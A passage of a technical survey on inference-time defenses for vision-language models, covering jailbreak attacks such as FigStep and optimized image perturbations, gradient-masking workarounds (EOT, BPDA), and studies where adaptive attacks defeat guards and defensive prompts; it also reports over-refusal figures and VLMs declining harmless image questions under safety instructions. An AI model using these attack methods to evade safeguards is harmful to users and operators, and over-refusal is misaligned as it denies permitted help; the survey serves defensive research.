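# Inference-time defenses for multimodal models: purification, caption conversion, defensive prompts and guard models

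## Defenses added around a finished model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers look for inputs, called jailbreaks, that draw out harmful answers anyway. Developers can respond by retraining the model, or they can leave it unchanged and add defenses at inference time, while it handles a request. The defender might clean the image, add a warning to the prompt, or run a second model that screens inputs and outputs. This is much cheaper than retraining, and many of these defenses work on a model that the defender can reach only through an API. The same approach applies to audio-language models.

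### How an image gets into a language model

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that describes what the patch contains. A projector converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model processes words and image together. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes the projector in Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL as a small two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of patch features into one "visual token". According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen3-VL's predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, puts the resulting vectors into the context like any other token embeddings. But safety training mostly uses text. It teaches the language model to refuse when a typed request produces certain internal states, and the same request can produce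 different states when part of it arrives as an image. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) adds that training a language model to use images often involves no safety examples and can weaken refusals the model had already learned.

Models can refuse harmful requests much less often when the request includes an image. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 972 paired samples from MM-SafetyBench, a public test set that has each request both as text and as text with an image. Qwen2.5-VL refused 82.00% of the harmful requests as text and 49.79% with an image. The refusal rate fell from 83.02% to 57.00% for GPT-5.4-mini, from 69.03% to 46.91% for Gemini-3-Flash, and from 41.56% to 0.62% for the older LLaVA-1.5. To check whether the image versions were just vaguer, the researchers asked two models to compare the versions,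 and these judged the intent to be the same in 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs.

They also investigated why models often fail to refuse harmful requests that include images. Using text alone, they estimated a direction in each model's internal states that separates refused requests from harmless ones. They then pushed the internal states of four open models toward refusal along that direction, using 50 harmless image requests per model. The models refused between 68% and 92% of these requests, compared with at most 18% when a push of the same size went in the opposite direction or an unrelated one. This suggests that the refusal mechanism still works when an image is present, but most harmful image inputs don't trigger it. A defense may therefore work without retraining if it changes the request into a form the model recognizes as harmful, which removing the image often does.

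The description of multimodal models as an encoder attached to a finished language model is becoming outdated. Qwen3.5 was trained on mixed text, image and video tokens from the start, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). Zhang and colleagues did not test Qwen3.5, so we don't yet know whether this kind of training narrows the gap.

### Perturbation attacks and readable attacks

A VLM can receive a request as text or as an image. Attacks that use images come in two kinds, and the difference matters for almost every defense.

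A perturbation attack changes pixel values by optimization, often too slightly for a person to notice. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, give the general form for an image classifier. Given an image x, the attacker looks for the change δ that achieves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(C(x+\delta,\,t),\,y)$$

Here C is the classifier's prediction over a set of text labels t, y is the correct label, L measures how wrong the prediction is, and ε caps the size of the change. With ε at 1/255, each colour value can change by at most one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Changes this small cut the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, from 87.40% to 1.00% on photographs of pet breeds. *Counting Circuits* (2026) notes that LLaVA-1.5 uses the image half of CLIP as its vision encoder.

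To jailbreak a model, the attacker optimizes the image for harmful text instead of a wrong label. The attacker picks a set of harmful sentences y₁ to yₘ and adjusts the image to minimize the sum of −log p(yᵢ | image) until the model becomes likely to write them. Pixels are easier to optimize than words because they vary almost continuously, so an optimizer can improve them in tiny steps instead of swapping whole words.

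A readable attack presents harmful content openly, as a picture or as text, and needs no optimized noise. FigStep, a well-known example, renders a forbidden instruction as an image of a numbered list with empty items, and the typed prompt asks the model to fill them in. Another version pairs a photo of a weapon with the question of how to make the object shown. Success rates vary widely between models. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 13 attacks and 15 defenses, measured a FigStep success rate of 4.20% on GPT-5 and 51.27% on the open model GLM-4.1V. Attackers can also combine readable and optimized content. HADES, which Ye and colleagues describe, puts the harmful words into the image as text, adds a harmful picture, and then appends an optimized one.

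An attacker's options depend on what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, architecture and gradients, which show how to change each pixel. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the replies. Between these two cases, an attacker may know or guess which vision encoder a closed model uses, optimize an image against public encoders, and hope it also works on the closed model. One such attempt made Google's Bard misdescribe images 22% of the time. Readable attacks need only black-box access, so anyone who can add text to an image can try one. An attacker who has the model's weights may still not know what defenses surround it, for example that the service compresses images first. Attacks designed with the defense in mind (adaptive attacks) are usually much harder to stop.

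### Where each defense acts

When a user sends a model an image with a typed question, a defender can intervene at six points before the answer reaches the user.

1. Clean the image. Purification processes the pixels before the model sees them, in the hope of destroying a perturbation while keeping the picture. BlueSuffix does this with a diffusion model, an image generator used here to remove noise.
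2. Replace the image with text. In caption conversion a model describes the image, and the answer comes from the description alone. ECSO does this only after the VLM has drafted an answer and judged its own draft unsafe.
3. Add a warning. A defensive prompt such as AdaShield's instructs the model to check the request for harm and refuse if it finds any.
4. Screen the input. A guard model, which is a separate classifier, labels the request safe or unsafe and can stop it. Some guards take images (GuardReasoner-VL) and some only text (WildGuard).
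5. Compare altered copies. Consistency detection rests on the idea that attacks are more fragile than ordinary questions. JailGuard makes several altered versions of the input and raises an alarm if the results diverge. CIDER removes noise from the image and checks whether its similarity to the question has shifted.
6. Screen the output. A guard model can also label the reply. MLLM-Protector goes further and has a second model rewrite a harmful reply into a safe one.

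These categories overlap somewhat. Jia and colleagues class ECSO and JailGuard as input processing, while Ye and colleagues class both as output checks, and either placement is defensible. In practice, ECSO's extra steps add computation. It drafts an answer and checks the draft, and if the check fails, it also generates a caption and a second answer.

The defenses covered here leave the model's computation alone, but others change it while the model runs. Some shift its internal activations, and others, such as CoCA, change the scores from which it picks the next word. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on prompts it refused as plain text. With an image attached, it refused only 15.9% of them. Subtracting one direction from its activations at one layer raised that to 61.9%.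 But the best direction differed between model families, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

A defense added around a finished model protects a service that the defender runs, but it does little for published weights, because anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the defense.

### Scoring a defense

Three measures recur throughout this literature. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the attacked system gives a harmful answer. Block rate is the share of inputs that a guard model stops, not counting the protected model's own refusals. Over-refusal is the share of harmless inputs that the system refuses or blocks.

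Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to three systems, with these (invented) results:

| System | Harmful requests blocked by guard | Harmful requests refused by model | ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | none | 75 | 18% | 5% |
| Model with a guard | 40 | 45 | 12% | 9% |
| Guard that blocks everything | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The few harmful requests missing from the first two rows got useless but harmless replies. The third system has a perfect ASR but is worthless because it never answers any request. An ASR figure is therefore of little use without an over-refusal figure. The number of requests a guard blocks can also be misleading. In the second row, the guard blocked 40 harmful requests but lowered ASR by only 6 points, because the model would have refused most of them anyway.

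A system's overall refusal rate can hide how little its guard contributes. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, put harmful requests into images and sent them to the open model InternVL3-8B behind two different guards. The multimodal guard blocked 99 of 100 requests and the text-only guard blocked none, yet the full systems refused 100 and 91 respectively. All 91 refusals in the system with the text-only guard came from the model itself, and would presumably disappear if the operator swapped in a more compliant model.

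The same split matters for over-refusal. OR-Bench-Hard is a set of harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a provider-side classifier blocked 17.4% of these prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the over-refusal came from the classifier, so retraining the model to refuse less could have removed only about a quarter of it.

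A defense that alters the image may leave the system willing to answer but wrong, which a measure of over-refusal would not detect. For this reason, *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracy on clean inputs among the standard metrics. Fu and Zhang give the example of TTC, a defense that adds its own counter-perturbation to each image. On a set of car photographs, TTC raised CLIP's accuracy under attack from 0% to 33.01% but lowered its accuracy on clean photographs from 52.00% to 48.16%.

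All of these attack success rates (ASR) and refusal rates depend on how replies are judged. Jia and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the reply scores at least 3 out of 10 for harm, 3 out of 5 for fit with the request and 3 out of 5 for detail, which is stricter than a plain safe-or-unsafe verdict. In the *Door-in-the-Face* experiments, a search for stock refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while model judges that read the whole reply put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Comparing ASR across papers is therefore riskier than comparing it within one paper.

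A low ASR can also mean that the model was too weak to follow the attack. MML, an attack that scrambles the request and asks the model to decode it, succeeded 0.33% of the time on DeepSeek-VL2, compared with 44.53% for the much simpler FigStep. The replies to MML scored 1.19 out of 5 for how well they fit the request, so DeepSeek-VL2 probably could not decode it.

### Three test inputs

A defense can work well against one attack and barely affect another. UniGuard adds protective noise to the image and a suffix to the prompt. On GPT-4o, it cut the success rate of an attack built from distracting sub-images from 23.00% to 3.53%, but reduced that of the MML attack only from 56.60% to 49.53%. It helps to judge each method against a few fixed cases, and the following three cover most situations.

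Input A is an ordinary photo with an invisible perturbation, sent with a typed harmful question. The perturbation is meant to stop the model from refusing. A defense could succeed by destroying the perturbation or by catching the question, since the harmful content is in text that any text filter can read.

Input B is an image containing a harmful request as readable text, paired with an innocuous typed prompt such as "Answer the question shown in the image." The image has no noise to remove, and the typed prompt contains nothing suspicious. When Zhang and colleagues tested this in their guardrail study, WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests when they were typed but none of the same 100 when they were shown as images, because it does not receive the image.

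Input C is a harmless photo of a medicine label with a question about the dose, which the model should answer correctly. One risk is that it refuses. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, found that VLMs given safety-focused instructions frequently decline questions about an image that they answer correctly under default instructions. A defense can also fail less noticeably, by blurring the small print or producing a caption that omits the number of milligrams.

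## Fixed attacks and attacks adapted to the defense

Suppose a developer puts an image-cleaning step in front of a VLM and tests it on 100 photos like input A, with perturbations that were made for the model without that step. This is a fixed attack, meaning one built without regard to the defense. ASR falls from 60% to 5%, which shows that these perturbations rarely survive the cleaning. To find out what happens when an attacker knows about the cleaning, the developer would need to run an adaptive attack, which optimizes new perturbations to get through it.

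Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defense is complete, using whatever the attacker knows about it and limited only by the threat model. A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do, for example that they have the model's weights and may change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

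Testers normally assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a small key is public. An operator who deploys a published defense should expect some attackers to have read the paper. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) allow a defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by sending queries. Random numbers generated anew for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction. They consider resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but far from sufficient.

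### Image classifiers that only looked robust

Much of the case for adaptive testing comes from failed defenses of image classifiers. Many of these defenses hid the gradients that attacks follow, so the standard attack failed and the defense looked strong, even though images that fool the classifier still existed. A step such as rounding has no useful gradient, a random step gives a different gradient each time, and a long chain of computations can make the gradient vanish or explode.

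Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defenses from the ICLR 2018 conference. Seven relied on hiding gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the seven randomly resized and padded each image. In its original evaluation, the strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and its developers ruled out an attack over many more random patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced accuracy to 0.0%. The other two defenses trained the classifier on adversarial images, and the original claims about them held up.

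By 2020 nearly every new defense came with an adaptive evaluation, but many of these evaluations were too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defenses they studied, although almost all had passed adaptive tests by their own authors. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an older defense without adapting it to the new one. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so the word "adaptive" in a paper is weak evidence without knowing how hard the testers tried to break the defense.

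*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) is the closest precedent for the defenses in this field. It re-tested nine defenses that run an optimization for each image, seven of which purify the input. The table shows four of those seven. Robust accuracy is accuracy on attacked images, here small photographs from the CIFAR-10 test set with pixel values changed by up to 8 steps out of 255.

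| Defense | Robust accuracy, authors' figure | Robust accuracy, re-tested | Same classifier, no defense | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Anti-Adversaries | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |

All nine defenses did worse than originally reported, and four weakened the classifier. ADP added some robustness but multiplied the running time by 176.

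A simple testing error inflated some of the figures. Test images were generated by attacking the undefended classifier with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and were then passed to the defended one. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when an attack fails. Because these classifiers were already fairly robust, most of the test images were unaltered. For one defense, SODEF, robust accuracy was 60.9% with these images and 52.2% when Croce and colleagues transferred actual perturbations.

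An attack that takes many small optimization steps should beat one that takes a single large step, an attacker with the model's weights should beat one without them, and attacks should succeed 100% of the time when there is no limit on the change to the input. If any of these fails, the defense is probably hiding gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defense can pass these checks and still hide gradients.

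### Testing random and non-differentiable defenses

Let x be the image's pixels, g the defense, such as a cleaning step, and f the model behind it. An adaptive attacker needs a perturbation that works on f(g(x)), not just on f(x). The attacker therefore needs to know how changing x affects the loss L(f(g(x)), y), which measures progress toward the attacker's goal y.

If g is random, the evaluator averages the gradient over n random draws:

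$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(g_r(x)),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f(g_{r_i}(x)),y)$$

Each rᵢ is a new draw, for example a different crop of the image. A gradient from one draw tends to produce a perturbation that works for that crop but fails on the next. Averaging gradients over several draws favours perturbations that work on most crops. Researchers call this expectation over transformation (EOT). Ten draws per step were enough against one defense that Athalye and colleagues tested, while Croce and colleagues used 200 against ADP. Randomness therefore increases the computation an attack needs but often doesn't prevent the attack.

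If g has no useful gradient, the evaluator substitutes a smooth function that behaves similarly. Most cleaning steps return an image close to the original, so the simplest substitute is a function that does nothing:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y)\Big|_{x=\hat{x}}\;\approx\;\nabla_z L(f(z),y)\Big|_{z=g(\hat{x})}$$

In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the evaluator runs the real defense on the current image x̂, then computes the gradient as if the cleaned image z had been the input. Each step points in a slightly wrong direction, but the attack usually still makes progress over many steps. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against JPEG compression and other defenses.

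A defense that survives BPDA may still fail against an attack that approximates its gradients more closely, because BPDA's substitute for the defense can be too crude. GDMP, a diffusion purifier, kept 75.59% robust accuracy under BPDA but only 24.06% when Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients through a shortened version of the purifier itself.

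An attacker who sees only a system's outputs can still search for inputs that defeat its defense. If the system returns scores, the attacker tries changes and keeps those that move the scores toward the attacker's goal. If it returns only a decision, the attacker looks for inputs near the point where the decision flips. Croce and colleagues used a decision-only search with 10,000 queries against Anti-Adversaries, and the defended classifier did exactly as well as the undefended one. Attackers can search over wording in the same way, by proposing prompts, scoring the replies and revising the best attempts. Caption conversion, defensive prompts and guard models are all open to this kind of search because it needs only the system's replies.

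### *The Attacker Moves Second*

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues applied this thinking to 12 defenses of text models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The defenses fall into four families: defensive prompts, training on known attacks, guard models that filter text, and methods that rely on a check hidden from the attacker. The researchers tested ten of them against prompt injection, in which instructions planted in an email or web page make the model act against its user, and only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks.

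They chose the attack they expected to work best on each defense. One attack used a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. Another used up to 800 queries in an evolutionary search, with a language model rewriting earlier attempts. They also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

Most of the 12 defenses had near-zero attack success in their original papers. The reinforcement-learning attack reached 98% against RPO, a defensive prompt, and 100% against two training methods, Circuit Breakers and StruQ. For a third training method, MetaSecAlign, the original paper reported 2%, but the search reached 96%. Data Sentinel checks whether the model can still repeat a secret key, and its original paper reported almost no missed attacks. The adaptive attacker made the model do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy,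 about as well as with no defense.

For the other seven, Nasr and colleagues ran both a fixed attack and their search on AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistants that use tools. They measured the fixed-attack figures themselves rather than taking them from the original papers. These results are for Gemini-2.5 Pro.

| Defense | Family | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
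|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | prompt | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | prompt | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | filter | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | filter | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | filter | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | hidden check | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

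PIGuard and MELON stopped every fixed attack but let most of the adaptive ones through. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and compares its actions across the two runs. On Llama-3.3-70B, the adaptive search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about the defense and 95% of the time when the attacker had its full details.

The results were less one-sided on GPT-5 Mini, where the search succeeded 75% of the time with no defense, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to close this gap but have not shown that it would. People did better than the search. For each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

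None of these experiments used images, so how far the results apply to multimodal attacks is partly a matter of judgment. The results on prompts and filters probably apply to readable attacks such as input B, since an attacker can reword text in an image as easily as typed text. MELON is loosely related to consistency detection, but purification and caption conversion have no counterpart among the 12. Perturbation attacks may well be harder to stop than text attacks if the attacker has the weights, since pixels are easier to optimize than words, but this advantage is much smaller without the weights.

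### Best-of-suite ASR

Many papers test a defense against several attacks and report the average ASR. But an attacker can try all of them and needs only one to work. Best-of-suite ASR counts a request as broken if any attack in the set succeeds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{suite}}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} s_a(b)$$

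B is the set of harmful requests and 𝒜 is the set of attacks. sₐ(b) is 1 if attack a succeeds on request b and 0 otherwise, so the maximum is 1 if any attack succeeds.

Suppose four attacks are run on the same 100 harmful requests. The first breaks requests 1 to 10, the second breaks 11 to 20, and so on up to 40. Each attack has an ASR of 10%, so the average is 10%, but together they break 40 requests, so best-of-suite ASR is 40%. If all four broke the same ten requests, best-of-suite ASR would be 10%. The average is 10% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the attacks break different requests.

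With eleven attacks, Zhang and colleagues found that best-of-suite ASR was about four times the average. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When they strengthened SemanticSmooth, a defense that paraphrases the prompt several times and takes a vote, average ASR fell from 23.5% to 22.0% while best-of-suite ASR rose from 81% to 83%.

Adding attacks to a set can raise best-of-suite ASR but not lower it, so the measure should be compared only between defenses tested against the same set. Taking the best result from eleven fixed attacks also doesn't make a test adaptive, and an attacker who designs a twelfth for the particular defense may do better.

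### Whether a broken defense is still useful

Real attackers usually have less time, skill and patience than a research team, so a defense that fails in the laboratory may still prevent some misuse. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block unsophisticated attacks. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine image-classifier defenses against adaptive attackers of varying strength who lacked full access, because a defense might work against them even if it fails against someone who has the model's weights.

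The evidence is mixed on how much harder these defenses make attacks. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of queries before a successful attack from 13 to 46, while Spotlighting raised it only from 13 to 14. These medians exclude searches that never succeeded, so they somewhat understate the effort required. In the human competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini-2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, compared with 0.4% when MELON protected it. But with PromptGuard, the success rate on Gemini-2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to fool, so the increase probably reflects who took part and how much practice they had. The same factors may have affected the MELON result.

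Even 46 queries are little work for a script. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Attackers can also share what works, so many unskilled people may benefit from one skilled person's work. The argument that extra effort deters attackers is strongest for a hosted service that limits queries and suspends accounts after repeated refusals. It is much weaker when the defense and the model are both public, because an attacker can run copies of both and practise without limit before sending anything to the real service.

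## Removing perturbations with diffusion models

A diffusion model is an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture appears. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, a defense for image classifiers. DiffPure adds enough noise to an incoming image to swamp a small perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. If this works, the perturbation disappears with the noise and the picture remains. Several defenses for VLMs, including BlueSuffix and CIDER, build on this idea.

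### How DiffPure works

The defender first chooses a time t* between 0, where the image is untouched, and 1, where almost nothing but noise remains. DiffPure jumps straight to that time by shrinking the pixel values slightly and adding noise:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \alpha(t)=\exp\Big(-\int_0^t\beta(s)\,ds\Big)$$

Here xₐ is the input image, which may carry a perturbation, and ε is a set of random numbers freshly drawn from a standard normal distribution, one for each colour value. The schedule β sets how fast noise is added, and α falls from 1 toward 0 as t rises.

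DiffPure then runs a pretrained diffusion model backwards from t* to 0. At each small step, the model estimates how to make the noisy image more like the photos it was trained on. DiffPure makes part of that change, adds a little noise, and repeats. The resulting image goes to the classifier or to a VLM.

The usual schedule raises β linearly from 0.1 to 20. At t* = 0.1, one tenth of the way, the integral of β is about 0.11 and α is about 0.90. DiffPure multiplies the image by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. A perturbation of 8/255 is about 0.06 on the same scale, so the noise at a typical pixel is about five times as large.

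DiffPure purifies images the same way regardless of the attack or the classifier, which was a large part of its appeal. In tests by Nie and colleagues, a classifier trained to resist small pixel changes had only 4.8% accuracy against an attack that slightly warps the image, while an ordinary classifier given images purified by DiffPure had 55.0%.

### Choosing how much noise to add

A larger t* hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. On CIFAR-10, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lifted robust accuracy from 77.43% to 81.40% under a BPDA attack and lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.03% to 89.02%. Nie and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the purified image x̂ can end up from the clean image x. With high probability,

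$$\|\hat{x}-x\|\;\le\;\|\delta\|+C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}+C_2\,\gamma(t^*)$$

where δ is the perturbation, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and γ(t*) is half the integral of β up to t*. The last two terms grow with t*, so more noise allows more damage. The first term never shrinks, so the formula doesn't promise that the purified image will be any closer to the original than the attacked one was.

The best t* depends on the strength of the attack, which the defender doesn't know. A purifier with a fixed t* will therefore add too much noise to some images and too little to others. Purification is also slow, because its running time grows in proportion to t*, and Nie and colleagues considered DiffPure too slow for real-time use. They also found that it can't undo attacks that alter an image's colours, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

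### DiffCAP

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, proposed DiffCAP, which chooses the amount of noise separately for each image. It adds noise by raising t in steps of 0.01. After each step, it encodes the noisy image with a CLIP vision encoder and compares the resulting vector with the previous one. When their cosine similarity reaches 0.96, DiffCAP stops adding noise and runs the diffusion model backwards from that point. The reasoning is that noise easily disrupts a perturbation's effect on the encoder, so the encoder's output should change quickly while this is happening and then settle.

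DiffCAP sets its threshold by adding noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images until the similarity scores of the two groups are statistically indistinguishable, then taking the average score of the clean images. The threshold hardly depends on the choice of images or CLIP version. It was 0.95 for colour photographs and 0.97 for black-and-white sketches, and DiffCAP beat DiffPure on both sets at any threshold between 0.95 and 0.97.

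The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 images per test, either clean or with a perturbation of 4/255. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people. Scores on the other two tests are the percentage of correct answers. TextVQA's questions are about text in the image.

| Test | No defense, clean | No defense, attacked | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, attacked | DiffCAP, clean | DiffCAP, attacked |
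|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO, CIDEr) | 115.5 | 3.1 | 106.5 | 105.0 | 120.4 | 116.9 |
| General questions (VQAv2) | 74.5 | 0.0 | 67.3 | 66.0 | 70.3 | 68.5 |
| Questions about text (TextVQA) | 37.1 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 22.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |

The attack makes almost no difference with either purifier. The remaining damage comes from the purifier itself, and DiffCAP causes less because it usually adds less noise. It takes about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 2.3 for DiffPure. Almost all of DiffCAP's time goes to the backward run, since each noise step and comparison takes only about 10 milliseconds.

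DiffCAP also slightly reduced hallucination (reporting objects that aren't in the picture). On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, it raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's F1 score, a measure that combines missed objects and false alarms, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. This test used images that had not been attacked, so it provides little evidence about security.

The jailbreak test is more relevant but small. Fu and colleagues gave MiniGPT-4 40 harmful prompts, together with images containing perturbations of up to 16/255 that were optimized to make it comply. It gave harmful answers to 24 prompts with the attacked images, 14 after DiffCAP had purified them, and 16 with clean images. DiffCAP removed the effect of the perturbation, but MiniGPT-4 still answered more than a third of the prompts because it often complies without any attack. The difference between 14 and 16 is too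 small to show that purified images are safer than clean ones.

### CoDefend

DiffPure and DiffCAP use diffusion models that were not trained on attacked images. Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025) instead trained the denoiser in *CoDefend* on pairs of images, one attacked and one clean. They started from InstructPix2Pix, a version of the Stable Diffusion image generator that edits images according to written instructions. During training, the model received the attacked image with the instruction "Remove the adversarial noise while preserving original image details" and learned to produce the clean one. CoDefend also uses a LLaMA-2 7B language model to write a short protective prefix for the user's question.

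CoDefend trained its denoiser only on images from the attack on Google's Bard, and its hardest tests used three other attacks. One of these, which optimizes images to produce a chosen caption, succeeded 95.36% of the time on BLIP-2, an older VLM, and 0% of the time after purification. DiffPure also reduced success to 0%, so CoDefend's advantage is in image quality. On clean images, a score for how well LLaVA-1.5's captions match the picture fell from 95.13 to 79.48 with DiffPure and to 90.96 with CoDefend's denoiser.

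The prefix helped less consistently. When BLIP-2 answered questions about images from the Bard attack, accuracy was 23.14% with no defense, 52.89% with DiffPure, 64.46% with CoDefend's denoiser and 65.29% with both the denoiser and the prefix. On the related model BLIP, under another attack, the denoiser raised accuracy from 50.42% to 58.82%, but adding the prefix lowered it to 50.42% again.

These tests all concern wrong captions and answers. Zhu and colleagues sent no harmful requests, so their ASR measures how often an attacker could dictate a caption, not how often the model gave a harmful answer. They call the added delay "non-negligible" but don't report it in seconds.

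### Does the noise drown the perturbation?

The argument for diffusion purification has three premises: the added noise masks the perturbation, the diffusion model restores the picture's meaning, and an attacker can't optimize a new perturbation through the whole process. Purification can stop an attacker who knows about it only if all three hold.

At any single pixel, the noise at t* = 0.1 is much larger than the perturbation, which makes the perturbation hard to see. But the perturbation works through thousands of pixels at once. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that typical perturbations on CIFAR-10 images had a length (the square root of the summed squared changes) of about 1.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 2.15 on the scale from −1 to 1. Random noise spreads evenly over all 3,072 colour values of such an image, so its standard deviation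 in the perturbation's direction is only 0.32. The perturbation is still about six times as large as the noise in that direction, so the noise doesn't erase it.

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as noise is added, but this doesn't guarantee that they are close by t*. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *ADBM* that noticeable differences often remain, and that adding enough noise to remove them would ruin the picture. Their solution, which resembles CoDefend's, was to train a diffusion model to start from noisy attacked images and end at clean ones. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 4.4 points over DiffPure. They tested the model against adaptive attacks, which CoDefend did not do.

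DiffCAP includes a proof that adding enough noise will restore the correct classification, but the proof requires far more noise than DiffCAP adds, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments. For example, if every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel image has moved by 2/255, and the classifier is right 99.9% of the time on noisy versions of the clean image, the theorem requires noise up to about t = 0.39. DiffCAP usually stops well before t = 0.075.

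For perturbations above 4/255, Fu and colleagues also set a minimum t of 0.04 to keep DiffCAP from stopping too early. An operator can't tell how strong an incoming attack is, so they would have to apply this minimum to every image, which would further damage clean ones.

Purification still works well against fixed attacks, which are made for the undefended model. In the LLaVA tests, these perturbations had almost no effect after purification, presumably because they depend on fine detail that even moderate noise disrupts.

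### Does the diffusion model restore the meaning?

A purified image usually differs from the original. Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean ones, increasing the average distance from 1.08 to 3.64. Their visual similarity score, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The diffusion model largely generates a new image that fits the content still recognizable in the attacked one, rather than removing the perturbation.

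Purified images mostly keep their main objects and scenes. A classifier still recognized 89.02% of clean CIFAR-10 images after DiffPure processed them, and DiffCAP barely affected the quality of LLaVA's captions. Fine detail is less likely to survive because the noise hides it and the diffusion model may fill it in incorrectly. This explains why DiffPure reduced LLaVA's correct answers by about a tenth on general questions but by more than 40% on questions about text.

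### Can an attacker optimize through the process?

An attacker who uses DiffPure's full gradient has to trace each pixel's effect through dozens of runs of the diffusion model, which takes more memory with every run. Nie and colleagues avoided this memory growth with the adjoint method, which recomputes the intermediate steps instead of storing them. They reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack with perturbations of 8/255, higher than the best classifiers trained on attacked images.

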